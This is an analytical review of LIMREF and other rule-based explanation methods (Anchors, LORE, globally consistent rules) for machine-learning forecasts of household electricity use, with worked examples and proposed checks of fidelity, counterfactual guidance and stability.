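Choosing the rule with the highest impact is also difficult because the search measures impact against the neighbourhood's mean, while the sorting compares each rule with the customer's own forecast. If the neighbourhood's mean is 400 kWh and her forecast is 569 kWh, a rule with a mean of 450 kWh has a positive impact but may count as guidance for lowering her consumption.

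For low forecasts, the weakest rule can have the highest impact. In the example of record 3, the rule "cat1 = B" has an impact of −9.85. The longer rule "cat1 = B and cat2 = C" also supports the output and has an impact of −2.08. Because −2.08 is the higher number, a literal reading of step 7 would select the longer rule, even though its group differs less from the average. A search for only the highest impacts might return neither rule. Rajapaksha and Bergmeir don't explain how they handle negative impacts. An analyst can search once for high impacts and once for low ones, then show the rule of each type whose impact is furthest from zero.

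### A forecast for February

The paper uses as an example one household whose forecast for February is 568.93 kWh. The household's mean daily consumption is 16.22 kWh, its highest is 30.75 kWh and its lowest is 0 kWh. The average temperature is 6.01 °C.

The text first gives this household's forecast as 129.27 kWh, but the table of its features and all the rules use 568.93 or 568.94 kWh. The larger figure is also more plausible, because at 16.22 kWh a day the household would use about 454 kWh in 28 days, more than three times 129.27 kWh.

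LIMREF produced rules for five of the six kinds of guidance. All consumption figures are daily, and the last column compares each rule with the monthly forecast.

| Guidance | Antecedent | Conditions the household doesn't meet | Difference from the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | mean consumption above 14.74 kWh | none | within tolerance |
| G3 | temperature above 5.95 and up to 6.01 °C | none | 170.45 kWh lower |
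| G4 | mean consumption above 14.74 kWh and lowest above 2.88 kWh | lowest consumption | within tolerance |
| G5 | temperature above 6.01 and up to 6.31 °C, mean consumption above 14.74 kWh and highest above 24.02 kWh | temperature | 110.64 kWh higher |
| G6 | temperature above 6.01 and up to 6.31 °C, highest consumption above 15.94 and up to 24.02 kWh, and lowest from 0 to 2.88 kWh | temperature and highest consumption | 216.6 kWh lower |

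In the customer's version of the supporting rule, her predicted consumption is 568.94 kWh "because you have mean consumption > 14.74kWh". The two are probably linked, because the forecasting model scales each household's readings by their mean, so a household that uses more should generally get a higher forecast. But the sentence repeats the customer's own forecast where an impact rule would give the mean for the group. The paper also omits the number of neighbours the rule covers and the neighbourhood's mean, so a reader can't tell how unusual the group is.

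The G4 rule is hard to use as advice. It supports only the claim that similar households whose lowest daily consumption is above 2.88 kWh get roughly the same forecast as the customer. The paper says that the rule's conditions "need to be satisfied" to maintain the forecast and that she can act on them, but she already has that forecast with a lowest daily consumption of 0 kWh. If she is happy with her bill, she has no reason to use more electricity on the day she uses least.

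### What the customer can change

Temperature appears in three of the five rules. Rajapaksha and Bergmeir acknowledge that customers can't act on the G3 rule, because nobody can control the weather. The rule's range, 5.95 to 6.01 °C, is also too narrow for a customer to aim for even if she could choose the temperature.

Such a narrow range may result from how LIMREF makes its neighbourhood. The bootstrap rearranges a household's consumption, and the paper doesn't mention changing the temperatures to match. If the temperatures stay the same, each real household and its 100 artificial copies share one temperature, and a range of 0.06 degrees could cover hundreds of histories from only a few homes. The condition would then identify those homes, or their location, without showing much about the effect of the weather.

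The temperature in the G5 rule is a more serious problem because the advice doesn't account for it. The paper advises the customer to keep her mean consumption at or below 14.74 kWh and her highest at or below 24.02 kWh when the temperature is in the given range. She already exceeds both limits, so the temperature is the only condition she doesn't meet. She misses it by the smallest possible amount, since the range starts just above 6.01 °C.

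Each group's mean is an average over different households, so the rules don't predict how this customer's forecast would change with temperature. At 6.01 °C she belongs to the G3 group, whose forecasts average 170.45 kWh less than hers, and at 6.02 °C she would move to the G5 group, whose forecasts average 110.64 kWh more than hers. Reading these differences as predictions for her household would imply, absurdly, that a hundredth of a degree raises her consumption by 281 kWh. To find out how much her forecast actually changes, the analyst could submit her own history with a slightly higher temperature.

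Of the five rules, only the G6 rule offers a way to use less. One of its two unmet conditions is again the temperature, and the other is her highest daily consumption, which would have to fall from 30.75 to 24.02 kWh or less. The paper says that meeting the conditions would reduce her consumption by 216.6 kWh, but lowering her peak alone would probably reduce it by far less. If only one of the 20 days was above 24.02 kWh, lowering it to that level would reduce her mean by 0.34 kWh, or about 2%. If the forecast fell in proportion, it would drop by 12 kWh. Households in the G6 group probably get much lower forecasts because they use less electricity on most days, and a lower peak is one sign of that.

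Rajapaksha and colleagues warn that an association in their software rules doesn't imply a causal relationship. Likewise, an association here doesn't imply that the change would lower the forecast, or that it would lower the bill.

The customer also can't change this February's forecast by altering the consumption features, because they describe days that have already passed. Changing her habits now would affect later forecasts, but only indirectly, because a forecast that starts in January is based entirely on its own earlier forecasts by the time it reaches February.

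Other households have the same problem. On average across the dataset, LIMREF's counterfactual rules used the month 69% of the time and the temperature 66% of the time, compared with 61% for each of the three consumption features. These rules are supposed to tell the customer what to change, but the two features they used most often are outside her control.

An analyst can avoid much of this by dividing the features into those the customer can influence and those the customer can't. For counterfactual rules, the analyst would accept a condition on temperature or month only if the household already meets it. The rule would then compare the customer with others in the same weather. If the analyst deletes the temperature condition from a finished rule, she has to recalculate the rule or search again, because the shorter antecedent covers more histories and has a different mean.

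Other counterfactual methods change the customer's own history instead of comparing her with a group. *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) reports that counterfactuals have been used widely for classifying time series but much less for forecasting. It describes ForecastCF, which adjusts a series step by step until the model's forecast falls within a chosen range. The customer could ask for a forecast below 500 kWh and see a version of her history that produces one. This is stronger evidence about the model than a group comparison, because the altered history does produce the lower forecast. But ForecastCF follows gradients, which usually requires access to the model's internals, and it returns a changed series of readings, which is harder to remember than a threshold.

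Later work on this approach includes *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (2025) and *ConTex* (2026). *Navigating Time's Possibilities* (2026) uses genetic algorithms, which improve a set of candidates by repeatedly combining and altering the best ones. They can work from a model's outputs alone, so they suit black-box models.

### Explaining the whole model instead

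Impact rules can also describe how the model treats all households. Rajapaksha and Bergmeir tried this by calculating the summary features for the whole dataset and running OPUS_IR on those features and the model's forecasts. This version needs no neighbours or artificial histories, and the rules don't need sorting because there is no single household to compare them with.

The same antecedent can give very different results in one customer's neighbourhood and across all households. Suppose the mean forecast is 500 kWh in the neighbourhood and 300 kWh overall. For histories with a mean consumption above 14.74 kWh, the mean forecast is 560 kWh in the neighbourhood and 550 kWh overall. That is 250 kWh above the overall mean but only 60 kWh above the neighbourhood mean. An engineer who wants to know where the model forecasts high demand needs the comparison with all households. The comparison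 within the neighbourhood helps to explain why this customer's forecast differs from those of households with similar patterns.

Whole-model rules can still help explain single predictions. After one search, the analyst can check which rules a household meets and sort them as LIMREF does. This takes far less computing than building a separate neighbourhood for each customer. It also applies the same thresholds to everybody, whereas LIMREF may give one customer a threshold of 14.74 kWh and another a different one.

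A rule for the whole population may fit a particular household badly. In the paper's experiment, the whole-model rules reproduced the forecasts less closely than the local ones did. The analyst could also choose an intermediate number of neighbours, such as 200 or 1,000. Rajapaksha and Bergmeir chose 50 to limit the computing time, and they say that how local an explanation should be is largely unexplored for forecasting.

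### Other studies

LIMREF was published in 2022 in the proceedings of AAAI, a major AI conference. No other published study, including from 2025 and 2026, is known to explain a model with impact rules proper.

Recent work on rule-based explanations mostly concerns classifiers. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) discusses LIMREF as related work, but PHAR turns feature-importance scores for time-series classifiers into rules. *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* (2026) covers CFIRE, a method whose rules also predict classes. CFIRE can assign rules for different classes to the same input, much as the 200-line file in the SQAPlanner example meets one rule for "defective" and another for "clean". The 2026 paper treats such conflicts as a flaw and removes some of the rules that cause them, while LIMREF presents contradicting rules to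 the customer as guidance. It is hard to say which choice is better without a study of how customers read contradicting rules.

The evidence for LIMREF comes from one dataset and one forecasting model. The competition also required forecasts for a full year ahead and supplied little data beyond past consumption and temperature. Rajapaksha and Bergmeir name these as the main limitations. With data on heating, appliances or insulation, the rules could have included conditions that a household can change.

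## Checking the rules against the model

Rajapaksha and Bergmeir tested LIMREF by comparing its predictions with the forecasts of the model it explains and with households' actual electricity use. An explanation can match one well and the other badly. Neither comparison shows whether the model uses the features in a rule. The analyst can find that out only by changing those features and querying the model again.

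### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces the model's outputs, and accuracy is how closely it reproduces the true values. Suppose a model forecasts 600 kWh for a household that then uses 400 kWh. An explanation that gives 600 kWh has perfect fidelity but an error of 200 kWh. One that gives 500 kWh is 100 kWh away from both numbers, so it is more accurate but has lower fidelity.

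In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's outputs. The table uses R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for predictions no better than the mean.

| Comparison | R² |
|---|---|
| Network and true costs | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the network, and the network | 0.92 |
| Linear model fitted to the network, and true costs | 0.67 |
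| Linear model fitted to true costs, and true costs | 0.78 |

The linear model fitted to the network describes the network fairly well, but it predicts the costs less accurately than a linear model built without one.

### LIMREF's results

Rajapaksha and Bergmeir gave the same neighbourhoods to LIMREF, a linear regression and a decision tree. They also fitted all three to the whole dataset, as global explainers. Their main measure was relative absolute error, which the organisers of the energy competition had used. They don't print a formula, but the usual one is

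relative absolute error = sum of |actual − predicted| / sum of |actual − mean of the actual values|.

For fidelity, the model's forecasts replace the actual values. An error of 0 is perfect, an error of 1 is no better than always predicting the mean, and anything above 1 is worse. The other figures in the paper fit this formula. Dividing each mean absolute error by the matching relative absolute error gives about 130.6 for every fidelity result and 142.6 for every accuracy result, as expected if these are the average distances from the mean.

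| Explainer | Fidelity error, local | Fidelity error, global | Accuracy error, local | Accuracy error, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.348 | 0.355 | 1.285 | 1.294 |
| Decision tree | 0.425 | 0.367 | 1.283 | 1.310 |
| LIMREF | 0.390 | 0.522 | 1.259 | 1.233 |

Among the local explainers, the linear regression reproduced the forecasts best and LIMREF came second. LIMREF was the most accurate, but all the accuracy errors are above 1. Its local error of 1.259 is about 26% larger than the error from predicting the mean actual consumption for every household. The comparison is slightly unfair because nobody knows this mean until the year is over.

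Much of the error must come from the forecasting model. The paper doesn't report the model's error, but its results set a lower limit. An explainer's average distance from the true values can't be greater than its average distance from the model plus the model's average distance from the true values. The global tree was on average 186.8 kWh from the true values and 47.9 kWh from the model. If Rajapaksha and Bergmeir used the same households and months for both comparisons, the model was on average at least 138.9 kWh from the true values. That is a relative absolute error of at least 0.97, so the model was at best barely more accurate than predicting the mean.

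LIMREF's greater accuracy is therefore not a reason to prefer it as an explanation, because when a model forecasts this poorly, an explainer that fails to match its predictions can end up closer to the true values.

Rajapaksha and Bergmeir conclude that the local explainers performed better than the global ones in fidelity and accuracy. By relative absolute error, this is true in four of the six comparisons. The global tree had better fidelity than the local trees, and global LIMREF had better accuracy than local LIMREF. The advantage of the local linear regression is tiny, and without repeated runs we can't know whether it would hold for a new set of artificial histories. The best support for local explanations is LIMREF's fidelity error, which was 0.522 for the global version and 0.390 for the local one.

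However, it is hard to know what that figure measures, because Rajapaksha and Bergmeir don't explain how they turned the rules into a single prediction. A regression or a tree gives one number for any household, but a household can meet several rules with different means, or none. Record 3 of the ten-record table shows how much the choice of method can matter. Its output is 2, and it meets the conditions "cat1 = B", "cat2 = C" and "num at 10 or below".

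| Way of predicting the output | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the supporting rule (cat1 = B) | 3.22 | 1.22 |
| Average of the three rules' means | 5.38 | 3.38 |
| Mean of the rule with the highest impact (cat2 = C) | 6.30 | 4.30 |

The first method is circular. A rule counts as supporting only if its mean is close to the model's output, so the analyst has to know the output before she can choose the rule that predicts it. If LIMREF's fidelity error is calculated from supporting rules, it is too low. In a fair test, the choice of rule would depend only on the inputs.

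### A rule about a feature the model ignores

Even a fair fidelity test can give a good score to rules about the wrong feature. Suppose a model receives x1 and x2 but uses only x1, returning 10 if x1 = 1 and 0 otherwise. The analyst submits 1,000 inputs, and x2 equals x1 in 90% of them.

| x1 | x2 | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 450 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 450 | 0 |

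The rule "x2 = 1" covers 500 inputs, and 450 of them have an output of 10, so its mean is 9. The overall mean is 5, which gives the rule an impact of 500 × 4 = 2,000. The mean for "x2 = 0" is 1. If the analyst predicts 9 when x2 = 1 and 1 when x2 = 0, she is off by 1 for 900 inputs and by 9 for the other 100. Her average error is 1.8, compared with 5 if she always predicts the overall mean, so the relative absolute error is 0.36. This is slightly better than LIMREF's fidelity score of 0.390, even though both rules use a feature that has no effect on the output.

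More data wouldn't help, because the difference between the two means is real. The rule would pass a holdout test on fresh inputs from the same source. Huang's program for removing derivative partial rules would also keep the rule, because it compares "x2 = 1" only with longer rules that are significant. The longer rule "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" isn't significant, because its mean of 10 is no higher than that of the other inputs with x1 = 1.

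If x1 is on the list of conditions, the search will at least rank "x1 = 1" first, with an impact of 2,500. The risk is greater if x1 is missing from the list, for example because the analyst replaced the raw inputs with summary features. The rule about x2 would then be the best one available.

The analyst can expose the problem by querying the model. She takes each of the 1,000 inputs, switches x2 while leaving x1 alone, and records the new output. Then she repeats the test, switching x1 and leaving x2 alone.

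| Feature | Difference between the mean outputs for 1 and 0 | Average change in output from switching the feature from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 10 | 10 |
| x2 | 8 | 0 |

The middle column measures an association, and the last column measures the result of an intervention. An impact rule gives only the association.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between language models. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages, scored how strongly each model favoured "yes", and compared the scores for each pair of models. The median r², the share of variation in one model's scores explained by the other's, was 0.72. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and compared the changes in score. The median r² for these changes was only 0.45, so models that gave similar answers often depended on different sentences.

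Part of the agreement on answers came from both models being right. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, r² was 0.66 over all the questions, but only 0.42 and 0.35 when Chlenski and colleagues grouped the questions by correct answer. The gap between the two kinds of agreement also narrowed, and it reversed for questions that both models answered correctly. Although the study compares models with one another rather than explanations with models, the same effect can inflate an explainer's fidelity. An explainer for electricity forecasts can score well just by telling large consumers from small ones. Calculating the error separately for households with similar mean consumption would show whether it can do more than that.

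Changing one feature at a time can create inputs unlike the original data. Switching x2 in all 1,000 inputs produces 900 in which x1 and x2 differ, compared with 100 in the original data. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Hooker and colleagues that shuffling a feature's values can move inputs into regions where the model had no training data. The analyst can therefore start by comparing real inputs that differ only in x2. The 450 inputs with both features at 1 and the 50 with only x1 at 1 all have an output of 10, so x2 doesn't affect the output when x1 is 1.

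The analyst can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose the model returned 10 whenever x1 or x2 was 1, and 0 otherwise. If both were 1, changing either one alone to 0 would leave the output at 10, and she might conclude that the model uses neither. Changing both would lower the output to 0. If a rule has several conditions, she should change them together as well as separately.

### Testing counterfactual rules

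People can misread a counterfactual rule in the same way. If x1 and x2 are both 0, the output is 0 and the rule "x2 = 1" has a mean of 9. Guidance in LIMREF's style would be that setting x2 to 1 increases the output by 9, but the output would stay at 0.

Rajapaksha and Bergmeir do not report testing whether meeting a rule's conditions changes the forecast by the stated amount. In their February example, that amount is a reduction of 216.6 kWh.

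The guidance would be straightforward to test over many households. For each counterfactual rule, the analyst edits the household's history just enough to meet the missing conditions, queries the model, and divides the change in the forecast by the change the rule suggests. A ratio near 1 supports the guidance. A ratio near 0 means the rule describes other households but not what would happen to this one, and a negative ratio means the forecast moves in the opposite direction from the one the rule suggests. Different edits can meet the same condition, so she should try a few and report the range of ratios.

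The closest published test is of SQAPlanner, the related method for software defects. Rajapaksha and colleagues made counterfactual rules for files that a model predicted to be defective, then looked at the same files in the next release. They did this separately for rules chosen by coverage, confidence and lift. Lift is how many times more common the predicted label is among cases that match the rule than overall.

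| Rules chosen by | Met the rule's conditions, among files whose prediction changed to clean | Met the rule's conditions, among files whose prediction stayed defective |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 87% | 33% |
| Confidence | 82% | 19% |
| Lift | 55% | 29% |

These differences are encouraging, but they are only associations. The model used 65 measurements of each file, and many of them may change between releases. If a file shrinks from 1,000 lines to 850 while fewer people work on it, the new prediction may have nothing to do with its length. Changing only the number of lines and querying the model again would have shown whether length affected the prediction.

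*Can We Trust the Actionable Guidance from Explainable AI Techniques* (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about explanations of software defects. Across 32 releases of nine large projects, following the guidance from current techniques did not guarantee that developers would resolve the predicted defects. The guidance also failed to identify the necessary modifications and differed from the changes developers typically make.

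### Repeating the explanation

LIMREF draws its artificial histories at random, so a second run for the same customer could produce different rules. If she gets a threshold of 14.74 kWh today and 19 kWh tomorrow, with no change to her data or the model, neither number is a reliable target. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists several reasons LIME's explanations can vary, including the sampling, repeated runs, small changes in the input and changes in the model.

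These causes need separate tests. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) isolates the sampling by holding the image, model and all settings fixed and redrawing the samples. It averages the rank correlation between the importance scores from each pair of runs. *ABLE* (2025) defines stability more broadly, requiring that an explanation should not change much with a new random seed or with a little noise in the input.

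The usual measures for rules depend on how many rules two runs share. The Jaccard coefficient divides the number of shared rules by the number of distinct rules across both lists. *MOSS* (2025) uses the Dice-Sorensen coefficient, which divides twice the number of shared rules by the combined length of the lists. If two lists of five rules share four, Jaccard gives 4/6 = 0.67 and Dice-Sorensen gives 8/10 = 0.80, so the analyst should state which one she used.

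Rajapaksha and colleagues ran SQAPlanner ten times for each file and obtained a median Jaccard coefficient of 0.92. Two other rule-based methods for explaining single predictions, Anchor and LORE, scored 0.79 and 0.42. This is a good sign for LIMREF, which comes from some of the same researchers, but SQAPlanner makes its neighbourhoods differently and predicts labels. The LIMREF paper reports no repeated runs. The SQAPlanner paper describes the coefficient as comparing features, so the score may not reflect changes in the thresholds.

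Exact matching of rules has the opposite problem. It treats "mean consumption above 14.74" and "mean consumption above 14.80" as completely different, even if they cover almost the same households. It is better to apply both rules to one fixed set of histories and calculate the Jaccard coefficient from the histories each rule covers.

Using real neighbours seems to make explanations more repeatable. In *ITL-LIME* (2025), the features that standard LIME selected from run to run had similarity coefficients of 0.79 and 0.87 in two of the settings. ITL-LIME and another variant that uses real cases instead of random ones scored 1.00. LIMREF is in between, because it finds its 50 real neighbours without randomness and then makes random histories from them. Repeated runs test only the effect of the random histories, so the analyst can also try 40 and 60 neighbours to see whether the choice of 50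 matters.

A good score for one model may not apply to another. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) tested explanations of models that make predictions from sequences of events. LIME's stability tended to fall as sequences got longer, with a correlation of −0.66 for a neural network but only −0.16 for boosted decision trees. LIMREF's forecasting model is neither of these, so the analyst should repeat the test whenever she changes the model.

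Small changes in the input can be a harder test than a new random seed. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues measured instability in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) by dividing the change in an explanation by the change in the input and taking the largest ratio among similar inputs. On German credit data, LORE had a fidelity of about 0.98 for all three models they tried, but its average instability was between 622 and 757, compared with between 2 and 26 for LIME. The size of the gap is uncertain because the ratio depends on how rules are converted into numbers, but high fidelity clearly didn't guarantee stability.

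Explanations for different people can also conflict. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) examines anchors, the rules that Anchor produces, for four types of model on each of three datasets. In all twelve cases, some anchors with different predictions overlapped, so one input could meet the conditions of both. An analyst can check for similar conflicts in LIMREF by collecting the rules from many households and looking for those whose antecedents overlap but whose means are very different. Such conflicts are not always mistakes, since each mean comes from a different neighbourhood, but they may confuse customers who compare their explanations.

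Repeatability is necessary but proves little by itself. A program that always returned "x2 = 1" for the model that ignores x2 would have a perfect repeatability score.

### A checking procedure

The checks below are in rough order of cost. The first three use only the outputs already on record.

| Check | What the analyst does | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Plots the outputs under each rule | They vary almost as much as all the outputs, or form separate clusters |
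| Coverage | Counts the inputs that meet at least one rule | Many inputs meet none, or most rules cover the same inputs |
| Cut points | Moves each threshold slightly and recalculates the impact | Most of the impact disappears |
| Fresh inputs | Submits new inputs that are not copies of the old ones | The rule's mean moves back towards the mean of a parent rule |
| Feature changes | Changes the rule's features separately and together | The output stays the same or moves the wrong way |
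| New neighbourhoods | Repeats the whole procedure at least ten times | The rule appears in only a few runs, or its threshold moves a lot |

The spread of the outputs under a rule can reveal a missing feature. In the example with x1 and x2, the outputs under "x2 = 1" have a standard deviation of 3, compared with 5 overall, but a plot would show 450 outputs of 10, 50 of 0 and nothing near the mean of 9. Something other than x2 must separate the two clusters. A narrow spread is less informative, because a feature that copied x1 perfectly would give a standard deviation of 0 even if the model ignored it.

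Coverage should be checked for the whole list of rules. In the ten-record table, the two significant rules together cover only seven records, leaving three without an explanation. Some methods for explaining single predictions have similar gaps. *ReasonX* (2026), for example, describes a method that takes its rules from a decision tree and may return none if the tree's confidence for an input is too low. An explainer's fidelity score should therefore be reported with the share of inputs it covers, because leaving out difficult inputs raises the score.

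Very high coverage isn't ideal either, although Rajapaksha and colleagues treat it as a strength and report a median of 89% for SQAPlanner. If an impact rule covers 89% of the inputs, its mean differs from the overall mean by only 11% of the difference between the means of the covered and uncovered inputs. If those two groups averaged 500 and 400 kWh, the rule's mean would be 11 kWh above the overall mean.

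When the analyst moves a cut point, the impact changes only because of the records between the old cut and the new one. For the column num in the ten-record table, the results are:

| Condition | Coverage | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| num at 4 or below | 2 | 7.82 |
| num at 7 or below | 3 | 8.93 |
| num at 10 or below | 4 | 5.74 |
| num at 11 or below | 7 | 1.27 |

Moving the cut from 7 to 10 adds one record and removes about a third of the impact, so ten records are too few to determine the threshold. In a larger dataset, a large loss of impact from a small change in the cut means that many records, or a few extreme ones, lie in a narrow range. LIMREF's temperature range of 0.06 degrees would be worth checking for this reason. The model may also have a real threshold there, and querying it on individual inputs would show whether it does.

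Fresh inputs should include the kinds of cases in which people will use the explanation. Eshbaugh trained a network on house prices from areas in the middle 80% of the income range. A linear model reproduced the network's predictions with an R² of about 0.65 both in those areas and in the richest ones, but only 0.29 in the poorest. An analyst who tested only middle-income areas would have missed the drop. The equivalent for LIMREF is to test the rules on households with unusually low or high consumption and on months with unusual weather, and to report the error for each group separately.

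## Choosing between impact rules and other rule-based explanations

An impact rule can pass all of these checks and still be a poor guide to any single output, because it describes an average. Suppose a model forecasts how much electricity a home will use for heating tomorrow. It returns 20 kWh if the home has electric heating and the weather is cold, and 0 otherwise. The analyst submits 200 inputs:

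| Heating | Weather | Inputs | Forecast (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| electric | cold | 50 | 20 |
| electric | mild | 50 | 0 |
| other | cold | 50 | 0 |
| other | mild | 50 | 0 |

The condition "electric heating" covers 100 homes with a mean forecast of 10 kWh. The overall mean is 5 kWh, so the impact is 100 × (10 − 5) = 500. But half of these homes have a forecast of 0 kWh and the other half 20 kWh, so predicting 10 kWh for each gives an error of 10 kWh every time. Predicting the overall mean gives errors of 5 kWh and 15 kWh, which also average 10 kWh.

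The rule is still useful to someone buying electricity, since the forecasts for these homes add up to 500 kWh more than those for 100 average homes. It is much less useful to a customer who wants to know why her own forecast is 20 kWh. LIMREF's sorting wouldn't reveal this problem, because the standard deviation under the rule is 10.05 kWh. Forecasts of 0 and 20 kWh are both within one standard deviation of the mean, so the rule would count as a supporting reason for either.

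If "cold weather" is on the list of conditions, the search ranks "electric heating and cold weather" first, with an impact of 750. If it isn't, the search ranks the rule with the divided outputs first. Anchors and globally consistent rules require the outputs under a rule to agree, so they exclude such a group.

### Anchors

An anchor is a rule under which the model's prediction almost always stays the same. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) define a rule's precision as the share of inputs meeting its conditions that get the same prediction as the input being explained, and they require an anchor's precision to be at least 95%. For a home with electric heating in cold weather, "electric heating" has a precision of 50%, while "electric heating and cold weather" has 100% and is an anchor. For a home with electric heating in mild weather, "mild weather" is an anchor by itself,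 so the anchor doesn't mention the heating.

The program starts with an empty rule and tries adding each condition that the input meets. To estimate a candidate's precision, it keeps the features in the rule fixed, varies the others, and queries the model. It spends few queries on clearly bad candidates and more on those close to the best. It then extends the ten best candidates in the same way and returns the anchor with the highest coverage (here, a proportion of inputs) among those it found.

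Because the program estimates precision from samples, its guarantee is probabilistic. Ribeiro and colleagues required 95% confidence that a rule's precision was high enough. If a rule's true precision were exactly 95%, 59 matching predictions in a row would occur slightly less than 5% of the time. Even a perfect rule therefore takes about 59 queries to confirm, and the program needs more because it compares many candidates. The guarantee applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the samples.

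People seem to understand when an anchor applies. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict a model's output for new cases, or to answer "I don't know". On census data about incomes, the students attempted 79.6% of cases without explanations and got 54.8% of those right. After seeing one anchor, they attempted 43.1% and got all of those right. Attempting fewer cases is sensible when a rule doesn't apply. After a second anchor, they attempted 62.3% and got 87.4% of those right.

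Anchors often cover few inputs. Across three datasets and three types of model, their average coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%. Predictions close to the model's decision boundary need especially narrow rules. In one example, the model gave a man a 57% probability of earning over $50,000, and his anchor had nine conditions. Some inputs may have no anchor, as the Alan Turing Institute warns. A rule that repeats every exact value of the input always qualifies, but if the program has cut numeric features into ranges, even a rule that uses every feature can cover inputs with different predictions.

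Unlike an impact rule, an anchor also makes no comparison with all inputs. If a fraud model labels 97% of payments as legitimate, the empty rule already has a precision of 97% for any payment labeled legitimate, so it meets the definition of an anchor without explaining anything.

Anchors are also harder to apply to numeric outputs, because two forecasts are rarely identical. Alibi's *Anchors*, the documentation for an open-source version, recommends the method for classification models. Ribeiro and colleagues note that anchors can explain any function of a complex output, so an analyst could ask whether the forecast is above 15 kWh. But this requires an arbitrary cutoff on the right-hand side of the rule, which impact rules avoid.

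### LORE

LORE gives a reason for a decision and lists changes that might reverse it. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues designed it for tabular data and decisions with two possible outcomes (*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, 2018). The heating example fits if we treat 0 and 20 kWh as two labels.

LORE creates its neighbourhood with a genetic algorithm. It starts with copies of the input, mixes and changes their feature values at random, and keeps the results that score highest. Results score higher the more similar they are to the original input. In one run, they also score higher if the model makes the same decision as for the original, and in another, if it makes the opposite decision, so the neighbourhood should contain many inputs of both kinds. LIMREF does not balance its neighbourhood this way. After ten generations, LORE trains a decision tree on the model's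 decisions for about 1,000 of the generated inputs.

LORE uses the path through the tree to the input's leaf as the rule. Its counterfactual rules are the paths to the opposite decision with the fewest conditions that the input doesn't meet. In the heating example, the tree might split on heating first and then, for homes with electric heating, on weather. A home with electric heating in cold weather gets the rule "electric heating and cold weather → 20". The other two leaves predict 0, and the home fails one condition on the path to each, so LORE returns two counterfactual rules, "other heating" and "electric heating and mild weather". The customer can act only on the first, by changing the heating.

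These rules always hold for the tree but may not hold for the model. Guidotti and colleagues tested this by changing inputs just enough to meet a counterfactual rule and then querying the model. On average, the tree and the model agreed on 58.8% of the changed inputs, compared with 96.2% of the original ones. With four other ways of making the neighbourhood, agreement on the changed inputs was 34.9% to 50.1%. Much of the drop may occur because the changed inputs lie just beyond one of the tree's thresholds, where a slightly misplaced threshold matters most.

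Huynh, Fürnkranz and Beck (2023), in *Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules*, point out that local models like LORE's usually don't match the black-box model perfectly, even within their own neighbourhood. They doubt that such approximations are valid explanations.

Two studies disagree on whether LORE or Anchor is more repeatable. In Guidotti and colleagues' tests, ten runs of LORE used more similar sets of features than ten runs of Anchor, for every dataset and model. The Jaccard coefficients for LORE and Anchor were 0.82 and 0.32 for one model of credit data, but 0.71 and 0.70 for the same type of model on criminal-risk data. Rajapaksha and colleagues found Anchor more repeatable in their tests on software defects.

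### Rules without exceptions

Someone who has been refused a loan may object to an explanation if another applicant meets the same conditions and was accepted. Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, therefore require rules to be globally consistent, meaning that they have no exceptions in a given database. In an example from *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the model predicted a high risk of default for all 700 people in the database with an external risk estimate below 63 and a revolving-debt burden above 73.

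The program finds the shortest rule of this kind by listing the conditions that the input meets and searching for the smallest set that excludes every record with the opposite prediction. For a home with electric heating in cold weather, 150 records have the opposite prediction. The condition "electric heating" excludes the 100 with other heating, and "cold weather" excludes the 100 in mild weather. The rule needs both conditions to exclude all 150. The program can also search for the rule that covers the most records. The program needs only a table of past predictions with two labels, so it works even if the analyst can't query the model.

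The guarantee holds for every record in the database, but not for every new case. The more records a rule covers, the stronger the evidence that it will hold for new cases. If the analyst chose a rule before looking at the predictions and found no exceptions among the 700 records it covered, she could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of new cases from the same source would be exceptions. With three records, the limit would be 63%. The program picks rules because they have no exceptions, so the true limits are higher.

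Rudin and Shaposhnik prefer the term "summary-explanation" for a globally consistent rule because the rule can hold even if the model doesn't use the features in it. Impact rules have the same limitation.

Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, held anchors and Rudin and Shaposhnik's rules to a stricter standard, which required a rule to hold for every possible combination of the other features, including combinations found in no record. On the census income data, they used each method to explain 10,000 predictions of a decision tree. A program called GeCo then searched for exceptions to each rule by keeping its conditions satisfied and varying the other features. It found exceptions to about 87.0% of the anchors and 97.4% of Rudin and Shaposhnik's rules.

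Neither method guarantees that its rules will pass this test. A rule fails if it has even one exception, but an anchor may have up to 5% exceptions, and a globally consistent rule may have any number outside the database. Some of the exceptions may also be very unusual people. Still, the result shows that readers shouldn't assume an anchor always holds.

Geng and colleagues compared these methods with their own. Two of their methods use GeCo to build rules, and GeCo also helped to check the rules, so their test on artificial classifiers is more convincing. Each artificial classifier was itself a rule, so the right answer was known. For rules with six conditions, only 7.8% of the anchors and 1.3% of the rules from Rudin and Shaposhnik's method included every necessary condition. The two methods that use GeCo found exactly the right rule every time.

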